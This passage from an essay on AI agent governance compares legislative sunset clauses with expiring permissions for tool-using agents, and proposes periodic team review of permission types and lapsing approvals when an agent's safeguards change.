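Legislatures have more experience with permissions that remain in use. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act as an emergency measure in 1974 and kept it or a successor in force until passing a permanent law in 2000. The US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020.

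Expiry dates can also strengthen the people who benefit from renewal. In *The Sun Also Rises*, Rebecca Kysar (2006) argued that temporary provisions in the US tax code encourage lobbying, because interest groups have to win support again each time a provision is about to end. Customers who have built their work around an agent would have a similar reason to press for renewal, and their reliance on it also makes withdrawal difficult.

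Texas has had more success. Under a 1977 law, most state agencies expire on a set date, usually every 12 years, unless the legislature renews them. A commission with its own staff reviews each agency beforehand. The state has renewed most agencies but abolished dozens. These examples suggest that an expiry date is more useful when somebody independent has to prepare a case before the decision. They do not establish a general rate of renewal, and frequent renewal does not prove carelessness, since many laws and agencies deserve to continue.

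AI agents could easily end up with the opposite arrangement. Claude Code's users already approve nearly all permission prompts, and a request to renew a familiar permission would probably get even less attention. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking too often causes fatigue and leads people to grant broad approvals that the system saves and reuses. Renewal can also happen without a person. In the five-plane design, a controller renews long-lived authority at intervals and logs each renewal. The log helps an investigator afterwards, but if the controller is a program that always renews, the expiry date has little effect on the total.

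Fewer, larger decisions would help. Suppose each of a company's 200 employees has given the office assistant 15 permissions that expire every three months. The 12,000 renewals a year would take 200 hours at one minute each, and most people would spend only a few seconds on each one. If a small team reviewed each of the 15 types of permission every quarter, it could spend an hour on each decision and need only 60 hours a year. The team could look at how often employees used the permission, what went wrong and whether a narrower version would do. The permission would lapse unless the team made a case for renewing it.

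If a permission expires in the middle of a task, the agent may leave the work half done, for example with a payment recorded but not sent. The company can stop new tasks from starting under the old permission, and either let a running task finish or have the agent save its work and wait.

A permission can also expire when the reason for granting it no longer holds. Zhang and Zhang propose a test of whether an old permission is still valid after a change in the agent, its task or the controls around it. For the office assistant, this would mean recording that the approval of the payment tool depended on a permission prompt. When version 5 removed the prompt, the approval would lapse, even if someone had renewed it recently. The reviewers would then have to decide whether the assistant should be able to make payments without asking.
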